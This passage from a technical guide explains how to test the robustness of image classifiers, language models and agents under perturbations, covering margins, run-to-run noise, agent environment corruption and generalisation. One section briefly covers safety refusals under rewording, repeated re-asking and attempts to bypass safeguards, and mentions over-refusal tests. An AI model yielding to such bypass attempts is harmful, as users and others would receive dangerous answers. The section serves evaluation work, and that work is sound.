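A comparison with a reference model can easily put the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules for releasing an update that must not get worse on any of several data slices, which could be perturbation families. The paper simulates 32 slices and an update that is just beyond the tolerance on one of them.

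| Release the update if | Harmful updates released |
|---|---|
| The estimated loss is within the tolerance on every slice | 41% |
| No slice shows a statistically significant excess loss | 99.7% |
| Every slice shows with 95% confidence that the loss is within the tolerance | 2.6% |

The middle rule favors noisy tests, since they rarely find a significant difference. On a small dataset of handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 images per class and a tolerance of three points, the last rule rejected every proposed update, including some that raised average accuracy from 94.8% to about 95.5%. When this happens, Zhang and colleagues keep the old model.

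Choosing δ is the hard part. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends using domain knowledge to choose it so that smaller differences don't matter in practice. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives more detailed rules for medicine. One approach is to preserve part of the accepted drug's benefit. If earlier trials put its advantage over a placebo between 10 and 16 units, a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%, of the benefit. For a forecasting model, the naive predictor could serve as the placebo. If the naive predictor's error under a sensor fault is 2 °C and the accepted model's is 1 °C, preserving half the advantage means allowing a new model an error of up to 1.5 °C.

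The European Medicines Agency adds that a preserved fraction doesn't by itself show that the loss is acceptable to patients. It also warns against settling for an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't support a proper one.

Machine-learning researchers sometimes base the margin on the precision of their test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) allows a two-point loss of accuracy, which it describes as the smallest margin its paired comparison can show, and tells users to choose a smaller one if wrong actions have serious consequences. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets the margin at half the comparator's benefit or twice the standard error of a baseline measurement, whichever is larger. The standard-error term means that a noisier measurement can widen the margin, which may be tolerable in research but shouldn't be allowed in a safety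 test.

A test can also make the new model seem non-inferior, whatever its faults, if the noise is too mild to cause many extra mistakes in either version. The road-sign team can check for this by including an older model known to fail in noise and confirming that the test rejects it.

### Small allowances add up

If each release is compared only with the one before, every release can meet its margin while the product gets steadily worse. For example, the road-sign classifier could start with a perturbed error of 2.6% that rises slightly with each release.

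| Releases | Error if each makes 5% more mistakes | Error if each makes 10% more mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 17.5% |

Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, with a margin of five percentage points on both sensitivity (the share of sick people the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. After two updates both were 1.25 points lower, although each update had looked like an acceptable trade-off. When updates were compared only with the latest approved version, both measures ended up well below where they had started.

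Comparing every update with the original model prevents gradual decline, but it can also let updates undo later improvements. In another simulation, the models improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The policy with the fixed reference did worst because it allowed updates that removed improvements patients already had. Feng and colleagues got better control by requiring each update to be acceptable against all previously approved versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cumulative budget. The road-sign team might allow half a percentage point in total over the product's life, so a release that uses 0.3 would leave 0.2 for all later ones.

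None of this makes the original model safe. If nobody tested the original in fog, a successor that is no worse in fog also has an unknown error rate there.

### Where the usual percentages come from

The best-documented conventions come from MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers run machine-learning models. Companies can gain speed by storing a model's numbers less precisely, so the rules require them to keep most of the reference model's accuracy. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) set the usual requirement at 99% of that accuracy, so ResNet-50 had to reach 75.70%, compared with 76.46% for the reference model. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) has targets above 93%, and *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses three levels. The last column of the table applies each figure to the road-sign classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 98%.

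| Accuracy to keep | Stated reason | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* | Easy to achieve with 8-bit numbers, without retraining | 3.0% |
| 98%, same benchmark, for MobileNet | Achievable after training the model to suit low precision | 4.0% |
| Above 93%, *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* | Community consensus | Below 8.9% |
| 99.9%, *MLPerf Automotive*, for two convolutional networks | Internal experiments confirmed that such networks can keep it | 2.1% |
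| 99%, same benchmark, for two driving models | Published low-precision versions fell between 99% and 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 95%, same benchmark, for a language model | Not a safety-critical task | 6.9% |

These rules are sensible for a speed contest, but most of the figures are based on what compressed models could achieve, and none of them concerns perturbed inputs. A developer who applies "within 1% of the reference" to a noise test is using a tolerance chosen for 8-bit arithmetic. For the road-sign classifier, that tolerance also permits 49% more errors.

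The 5% figure has several origins. In the bio-creep simulations it is a setting, not a recommendation for real devices. Kielhöfer and colleagues took their default tolerance of 0.05 from hypothesis testing. The figure also appears in a guide by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, but there it is the severity of the perturbation, not an acceptance threshold. In the guide's example, the tester randomly changes 5% of the words in each report given to a system that detects false reports. Under the guide, documenting the thresholds is up to the provider.

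Software examples can also turn into conventions. *For foundation models precision matters but stability matters more*, from John Snow Labs, includes sample settings for the testing library LangTest that require a model to pass 60% of cases by default and 70% when the text is in capitals. It gives no reason for either number. A team that copies the settings accepts failures in up to 40% of cases without having decided that this is tolerable.

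A customary figure still has advantages. It's available before the test, and a developer can't easily adjust it to suit a disappointing model. It also makes products comparable, provided everyone uses the same formula. For the road-sign classifier, a limit of "10%" could allow a perturbed error of 2.2% (10% more errors), 11.8% (a relative 10% drop in accuracy) or 12% (an increase of ten percentage points).

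Anyone who adopts such a figure should therefore convert it into errors and check it against a few plausible failure rates. If the car could tolerate an overall error of 2.15%, as in the earlier example, the exposure formula shows that keeping 99% of accuracy would be enough only if at most 15% of signs were perturbed, and keeping 95% would be enough only up to about 3%.

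## Applying the test to language models and agents

A perturbation test on a language model follows the same steps as one on a camera, but text has no equivalent of the standard deviation of sensor noise. Changing a few words can also change the correct answer. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so its error can vary between runs even on unperturbed inputs.

### Perturbing text without changing the question

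Tests of language models usually replace the noise scale with a perturbation rate. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives each eligible token (a word or part of a word) the same probability of receiving a typo, then raises that probability in steps. In programming tasks, it adds typos only to the written description, so that they don't break the code the model has to complete.

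Specifying a typo rate makes a test repeatable, but the same rate can affect scores very differently in different languages. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typo rate of 10% left the average score of Google's Gemma models about the same in English (56.4 clean, 57.5 with typos) but lowered it from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. Passing the test in English is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass it in Russian.

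Rewording is harder to control because it can change the request itself. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for another planet, using a baseline prompt and five rewordings. GPT-6 Astra's mean score rose from 3.07 to 5.07 with one rewording. But that rewording says the creature "evolved" on the planet, which arguably makes it a different request, and each mean comes from only ten responses.

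Developers therefore have to check that altering a prompt hasn't changed its correct answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool with 68 text perturbations and uses a language model to judge whether each altered text still means the same as the original. Changes to formatting always passed, while word-level changes such as typos and dropped words passed 74% of the time. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower check of whether the altered prompt has the same correct answer and still contains the information needed to find it. In 99.8% of the cases checked, the altered prompt kept all the crucial information. The narrower check suits a perturbation test better, because a change can affect a prompt's meaning without affecting the answer. For example, adding an emotional appeal to a question about the capital of France slightly changes the prompt's meaning,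 but the correct answer is the same.

Judges also make mistakes. In one of Tran's examples, the judge rated "What is the capital of France" as equivalent to a reworded version beginning "Why did the capital of France". People should check a sample, as three expert annotators did for the riskiest changes in *Brittlebench*. The check should also confirm that the wording changed enough, because near-copies make the test too easy. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two language models independently judged whether 285 reworded prompts kept their meaning and changed their wording, and 262 prompts remained in the final comparison.

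### The performance drop rate

Researchers who test prompts often report the performance drop rate (PDR), which *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced to compare models and tasks with different clean scores:

PDR = 1 − perturbed performance / clean performance

When performance means accuracy, the PDR is one minus accuracy retention. A fall from 80% to 76.8% gives a PDR of 4%, although the number of errors rises by 16%. A negative PDR means the model did better on the perturbed prompts. *PromptRobust* tested models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but the formula is still used.

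### Separating the perturbation from run-to-run variation

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Results still varied at temperature 0, where the output should in theory be fixed, because of rounding and the way servers group requests.

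Setting the temperature to 0 can also change a model's performance. The model DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0. A team should test at the temperature it will use in operation, and repeat the test on unperturbed inputs to measure how much the score varies between runs.

Suppose a team tests a customer-service assistant on 500 questions, first as written and then with typos. The team runs each version five times and counts the correct answers.

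| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 400 | 382 | 391 | 379 | 388 | 388 |
| With typos | 384 | 391 | 380 | 394 | 386 | 387 |

1. The first run of each version gives a PDR of 1 − 384/400, or 4%.
2. The five clean runs have a standard deviation of 8.2 correct answers. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 8.2 × √2, or 11.6, so a gap of 16 isn't unusual.
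3. The means give a PDR of 1 − 387/388, or 0.3%. The first clean run was simply a lucky one.
4. The standard error of the difference between the means is 4.4 answers. With so few runs, the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is about 1.9 instead of 1.645, so the upper bound on the drop is 1 + 1.9 × 4.4, or about 9.4 answers. That is a PDR of 2.4%.

The assistant would pass a threshold of 3%, but the result would be inconclusive for a threshold of 2%.

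This bound covers only these 500 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to which questions were drawn. Repeated runs measure only prediction noise. To make a claim about future questions, the team can bootstrap whole questions, keeping each question's ten results together. Repeated runs are still worthwhile because Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when models answer the same questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the results and averaging over repeated runs reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

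Counting changed answers can reveal effects that cancel out in average accuracy. When Tran swapped easily confused words, accuracy barely changed on any model, but about 50 answers changed on each. If a model samples its answers, some will differ between runs even without a perturbation, and the team has to subtract those changes. For example, if 14% of answers differ between a clean run and a perturbed run, and 12% differ between two clean runs, the perturbation accounts for only about two percentage points.

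Open-ended answers can vary widely between clean runs. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. On average, 76.5% of the themes in a pair of runs had no match in the other run. This fell to 10.4% when an agent worked from a stored list of themes.

An agent's working environment adds variation to its scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the computing resources available to an agent changed its score on a coding benchmark by up to six points. The clean and perturbed runs therefore need the same memory and time limits, and alternating them is better than running them on different days.

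### Are newer models more stable?

Romanou and colleagues compare two commercial models from 2025 with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The figures below are the percentage points lost under the worst perturbation in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
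|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The commercial models handled padding much better than the others did, but word-level changes lowered their scores about as much. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its results, but in a separate test with three word-level changes, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. All the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and reported the worst result in each group.

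*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds no clear progress between older model generations either. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 52.3% to 51.0% and GPT-4.1's from 76.3% to 73.7%. With about 400 questions per model, the two losses differ by only about five answers.

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same science questions in 12 prompt templates. Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when scored by the probabilities it assigned to each option, but only 0.005 when another language model judged its written answers. Before attributing a drop in accuracy to the model, a team should read a sample of the answers that its software marked wrong.

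Newer models are more accurate, and the better ones seem less affected by stray punctuation. There is little evidence that they handle typos better. Neither the punctuation comparison nor the typo comparison includes the frontier models of late 2026, so the question remains open for those models.

### A combined index for vision-language models

*BRUCE*, from August 2026, tests seven vision-language models on chemistry and mathematics questions with images. It blurs, rotates and crops the images and lowers their contrast, each at four severities, then combines four measures into one index:

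index = ¼ × (PDR + calibration drift + loss of prediction diversity + failure severity)

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the drift is the change in its calibration error. Prediction diversity is the entropy of the model's answers over the whole test, which falls to zero if the model starts answering "A" to everything. Failure severity weights the types of new mistakes. These are some of the results on the easier chemistry set:

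| Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | PDR | Index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 1.3% | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 3.5% | 0.073 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 0.100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 0% | 0.182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 25.6% | 0.348 |

LLaVA has the best PDR and the second-worst index in this table. Its accuracy didn't change on the mathematics set either, which suggests that it may hardly have used the images. The extra measures can therefore reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in accuracy, but the index is a poor basis for a threshold. Nobody can convert 0.182 into a number of wrong answers, and the equal weights aren't based on harm. When a model provides no confidence scores, *BRUCE* averages the other three measures, which can change how models compare. A model with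 0.2 on those three and no calibration drift scores 0.15 if it reports its confidence and 0.20 if it doesn't.

The harder chemistry set shows how unreliable a PDR can be. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 46 questions. Qwen's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 17.8% under perturbation, a PDR of −37%, but that is a difference of about two questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the clean images, so its PDR is undefined, yet it scored 13.6% when the testers progressively cut away parts of the images. *BRUCE* argues against an implementation error because the zero recurred in repeated runs. But those runs used the same prompts and answer-extraction software, so a fault in either would have recurred too.

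### Corrupting an agent's environment

An agent takes many actions, and something can go wrong in its environment at any point. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine everyday problems to each of 369 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, producing 3,321 corrupted tasks. Some problems change what the agent sees, such as pop-ups, a new screen resolution or overlapping windows. Others interfere with its work, such as an accidental click or a minimised application. The rest break the starting conditions, such as a lost network connection.

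The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.21% of the clean tasks. Its reported average is 18.74%, a PDR of 22.6%, but that average includes the clean score. Over the nine corruptions alone, the average is 18.13% and the PDR is 25.1%. The PDR also varies widely between corruptions. It is 58% for pop-ups and 57% for login verification, but only 4% for marks on the screen. That 4% drop is about three tasks out of 369, which could easily be run-to-run variation.

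Most of the general-purpose models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed fewer than one in ten clean tasks, so their success rates had little room to fall under perturbation. These models are also well behind current ones. For both reasons, the study's design is more useful than its scores.

Some corruptions change what the agent should do, so they are not perturbations in the strict sense. If a task needs the internet and the connection is down, or a login needs a password the agent doesn't have, the agent should stop and report the problem. A test that counts only completed tasks would score that response as a failure, so a team should define the correct behaviour for each corruption separately.

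Sun and colleagues also built an improved agent that averages 22.89%, again including the clean score. Its gain is hard to interpret because they trained it on 128 tasks from AgentHijack. The agent also checks for errors at the start and asks for the environment to be reset, which removes some corruptions instead of testing whether the agent can complete the task despite them. This is a sensible safeguard in a product if someone is available to reset the environment.

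### When the measured quantity is safe behaviour

The same test can check whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users reword them. The clean error is then the share of harmful requests that the model complies with in their original wording.

The choice of formula matters even more for language models and agents. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 10,000 harmful requests in their original wording and 10 in 10,000 after ordinary rewording. The share it declines falls from 99.99% to 99.90%, a PDR of only 0.09%, but the number of harmful answers rises tenfold. The tenfold rise is closer to what a safety team needs to know, but it is hard to measure. A test with 1,000 requests would probably find no failures with the original wording, which would leave the ratio undefined.

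A limit of twice the clean rate would reject a model that goes from 1 to 3 failures in 10,000 but pass one that goes from 500 to 900. The team therefore also needs an absolute cap on the perturbed rate, as in the joint criterion. The cap should depend on how many harmful requests the team expects and how much damage an answer could do. If a service receives 100,000 such requests a month, a cap of 0.1% allows up to 100 harmful answers a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need to test about 3,000 different requests and see no failures.

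Refusals also vary when the wording stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance). A team that tried each wording only once would attribute many of these changes to rewording. Part of the variation came from the grading. For one model, verdicts changed for 32% of requests according to one judge and 27% according to another.

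Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is enough to find a model's usual verdict, but if a single harmful answer would be serious, the team should measure the share of all attempts that fail. A model that declines a request 17 times out of 20 usually refuses, but a user could still get a harmful answer by asking again.

A model that refuses every request would pass all of these tests, so the team should reword harmless requests as well. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes about 10,000 prompts built from 2,000 harmless prompts and their paraphrases. The prompts test whether a model accepts one wording and refuses another that means nearly the same.

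Deliberate attacks need a separate test. MLCommons, the organisation behind the MLPerf benchmarks, defines a "Resilience Gap" as the difference between a model's safety performance in normal conditions and under attempts to bypass its safeguards. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings. As with any measure of degradation, readers need the underlying scores as well as the gap.

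### Small losses over many steps

An agent may need dozens of correct steps to finish a task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows how the task success rate changes when a perturbation lowers p from 99% to 98%.

| Steps | Task success at 99% per step | Task success at 98% per step | PDR for the task |
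|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 18% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 64% |

A threshold of "at most 2% PDR" on single steps would pass this agent, although under perturbation it fails about a third of 20-step tasks, up from less than a fifth. The team can instead calculate the per-step threshold from the success rate it wants on the whole task. To complete 80% of 20-step tasks under perturbation, the agent needs a success rate of 0.8^(1/20), or 98.9%, on each step.

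Agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes. If the agent in the table corrects half of them, its success on 20 steps is about 90% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower one. But a perturbation may also make mistakes harder to notice. Sun and colleagues describe agents that attributed a screen change to their own previous action when an accidental click had caused it. Early mistakes can also alter the rest of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of the tokens and went on to use different solution strategies. Step-level results are therefore useful for planning, but the acceptance test should perturb whole tasks.

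The team should also repeat each test, because an average may not show how dependable an agent is. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each and solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent's score on one office task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs from the same starting state. A perturbation could leave the average success rate unchanged while reducing the number of tasks that an agent completes every time. If people will rely on the agent without checking its work, the team should set a threshold for that number too.

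## What a pass says about unforeseen inputs

A road-sign classifier that passes its test on noise and blur may later be given a photograph of a sign half covered by a sticker. Its developers haven't measured its error on such signs. Testing it on a million noisy photographs instead of 10,000 would lower the upper bound on the degradation ratio under noise from 1.42 to 1.31, but the error on stickered signs would remain unknown. To conclude anything about that error, the developers have to assume that results carry over from the perturbation families they tested to those they didn't.

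### What random sampling would allow

The assumption is easiest to justify if chance decides which families the team tests. Suppose the k tested families and the next one to turn up in use all come at random from the same pool. Each of the k + 1 families is then equally likely to be the one on which the model does worst, so:

P(next family is worse than all k tested) = 1 / (k + 1)

With 15 tested families, the chance that a new family is worse than all of them is 1/16, or about 6%. If five new families appear, the chance that at least one is worse than all 15 is 5/20, or 25%.

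A similar calculation limits how many families would fail. If all k pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of the pool that would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 18% for 15 families. The team would need 59 passes to get it below 5%. Even with ideal sampling, then, 15 passes are compatible with failure in almost one family out of five. (This treats every pass as correct. Sampling error within each family makes the true bound somewhat higher.)

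In practice, hardly anyone samples this way. Testers choose noise and blur because a few lines of code produce them, while a cracked lens or a peeling sign takes much more work to simulate. The tested families therefore come from a different pool than the ones met on the road. Lists also contain near-duplicates, such as the three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. If all 15 gave only as much information as four independent draws, the upper bound on the share of failing families would be 53% instead of 18%. Developers also usually know the list during training, so they can prepare the model for only the tested families.

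Selection can also make a list too hard. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, started with 31 ways of corrupting images of handwritten digits and kept 15 that covered a wide range and made networks fail in different ways. They also tuned the severity of each until it exposed weaknesses. A family of corruptions that turns up in use could easily be milder than these. The chance that the next family is worse than all the tested ones may be well above 1/16 or well below it, and we can't tell which from the test results.

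### Training on every family but one

One way to study the gap is to train a model on many families and test it on one it has never seen. Mu and Gilmer did this with a small network and all 31 of their original corruptions, leaving out each in turn. Training on the other 30 raised average accuracy on the omitted corruption only from 90.4% to 91.7%, which removed about one error in seven. Training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%, which removed almost four in five.

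*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports an even sharper contrast, using photographs from 16 categories. Networks trained on a single distortion recognised images with that distortion better than people did. But a network trained on impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two noises look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one of the two noises. Both were accurate on everything they had trained on, but they got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise, compared with 6.25% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

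These networks are old and were trained on far less data than current ones, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but the design of the experiment is still instructive. A developer who had tested one of those two networks only on the eight kinds of image it was trained on would have seen good results on all of them and no sign that accuracy would collapse on the ninth.

### When robustness carries over

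Robustness does sometimes carry over, and the best explanation is that it depends on similarity. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random to make a model more robust. They measured how closely the training changes resembled each test corruption:

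1. Apply a change to a set of images and record how much it shifts the activity in a network's last hidden layer, on average.
2. Do this for many random changes from the training recipe and for the test corruption.
3. Take the distance between the corruption and the nearest of the training changes.

They repeated this for 512 training recipes. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Some similarities are easy to miss. For instance, none of the recipes included motion blur, but those that overlaid shifted copies of an image reduced error on motion-blurred images, because the overlaid copies look blurred.

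Mintun and colleagues tested what happens without such similarities. They created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both collections (58.1% and 57.7%). The table shows how many percentage points of error each training method removed.

| Training method | Error removed on ImageNet-C | Error removed on the dissimilar corruptions |
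|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of simple edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (textures from paintings) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple edits) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C, so both would pass or both would fail any threshold set there. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its benefit, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. The choice of dissimilar corruptions also matters, since without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than ordinary training.

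More recent results are more encouraging. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on a mixture of real and computer-generated images, many of them repainted in the style of artworks, along with simple random edits. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 19.8 points on the standard corruptions and by 15.6 on dissimilar ones. The gains were 24.6 and 13.7 points on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, and 7.4 and 3.4 points for a pretrained vision transformer, a more modern type of network. About half to four-fifths of the improvement therefore carried over to the dissimilar corruptions, but the standard test overstated the improvement in every case.

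### Families that only seem new

Researchers often report results on "held-out" corruptions, but these can be weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen inputs because they can closely resemble the training corruptions. In *BIRD* (2025), for example, the models that transfer their robustness to others train on 15 corruptions, and the test uses four more: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Speckle noise closely resembles the three noises in training, and Gaussian blur resembles the four blurs. All four test corruptions come from an extra set that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for validation, which Mintun and colleagues had already considered too similar to the main set to serve as a held-out test.

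The problem also occurs outside classification. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes robustness to unseen distortions as the property that researchers claim most often and can verify least often. One of its examples is a system trained on blur of one width and tested on another. The study's own watermarking systems were trained without distortions, so all 32 test settings were new to them. Tests tend to reveal more when they differ more from training. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) compares three methods that combine sound and video. All three were trained on inputs with missing parts and lost accuracy when the test added Gaussian noise instead.

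Training data collected from the web can contain the test corruptions without anyone adding them deliberately. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of 400 million web images and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Such pictures may matter even if they are rare. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. Passing a blur test therefore shows that a web-trained model can handle blur, which is useful, but it is poor evidence of how the model will handle changes absent from its training data.

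Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web and tested 58 models on them. They also trained one large vision transformer on the same six distortions. Before this training, it was right on 99.8% of clean images.

| Distortion | Accuracy before training on it | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of other pictures stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic of small pictures in matching colours | 45.2% | 80.6% |
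| Picture rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Overlapping circles, squares and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours, like a faulty screen | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The right-hand column shows that most of the distorted images still contained enough information for a correct answer, though perhaps in cues that people wouldn't use. In the middle column, the same model's accuracy ranged from a quarter to almost nine-tenths, so it is risky to predict the result for one family of distortions from the result for another.

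These figures don't estimate how a model would do on a typical unforeseen input. Li and colleagues chose distortions that gave models trouble and made the strongest level so severe that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. The comparison between models matters more to an assessor. The models looked similar on ImageNet-C, where accuracy had levelled off, but differed widely on the new distortions, so a threshold on the old corruptions would have passed strong and weak models alike.

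The study also compared models with 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers under laboratory conditions. The best models matched or beat the best people, and did much better on the pasted patches, the geometric shapes and the checkerboard. In 2018, people were still far ahead. Some current models handle strange images better, and exposure to the exact test corruptions can't easily explain the improvement.

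### Do synthetic tests predict real conditions?

Most perturbation tests alter existing inputs by computer, but the changes that matter are those that occur in the real world. Taori and colleagues compared robustness to both kinds of change by testing 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions used synthetic changes, including 38 kinds of corruption. Others used unaltered images from new sources, such as newly collected photographs and video frames. After accounting for each model's clean accuracy, they found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

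Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several of the natural sets, but it didn't always work. One network trained on 300 million Google images was 1.1 points more accurate than its clean accuracy predicted, while another trained on the same images was 0.2 points less accurate than predicted. All these models date from 2020 or earlier.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on synthetic blur did track results on these. They also collected 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. Training with AugMix and a second augmentation method reduced ResNet-50's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change on ordinary photographs (7.9% and 8.0%). But classifiers trained on North American shopfronts had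 roughly double the error on French ones, and none of the augmentation methods helped much. No method they tried improved robustness consistently.

The two studies' results may differ because they used different synthetic and real changes. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to a synthetic change carries over to a real one if the network represents the two similarly. Synthetic blur resembles real blur, but neither noise nor blur resembles the differences between American and French shopfronts. Mintun and colleagues didn't test this explanation on real images, though it fits their other results well.

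*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It compares each model's score on ImageNet-C's corruptions, at the middle severity, with its score on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
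|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions together | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic snow is a good guide to real snow, although the two look different to people. Synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog, and synthetic frost is a better guide to it, so a perturbation may not represent the condition it is named after. A team can find out whether it does only by collecting some real images.

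Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. That conclusion may be reasonable for choosing between models, but it is too strong for an acceptance test. A correlation measures whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the other. If every model made three times as many mistakes in real snow as in synthetic snow, the correlation could still be perfect, and a model that met its cap in the test could far exceed it on the road. Part of the correlation may also exist because better models do better on everything, the effect that Taori and colleagues removed.

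### Random noise and deliberate attacks

A model can have a tiny failure rate under random noise and still be easy to fool, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

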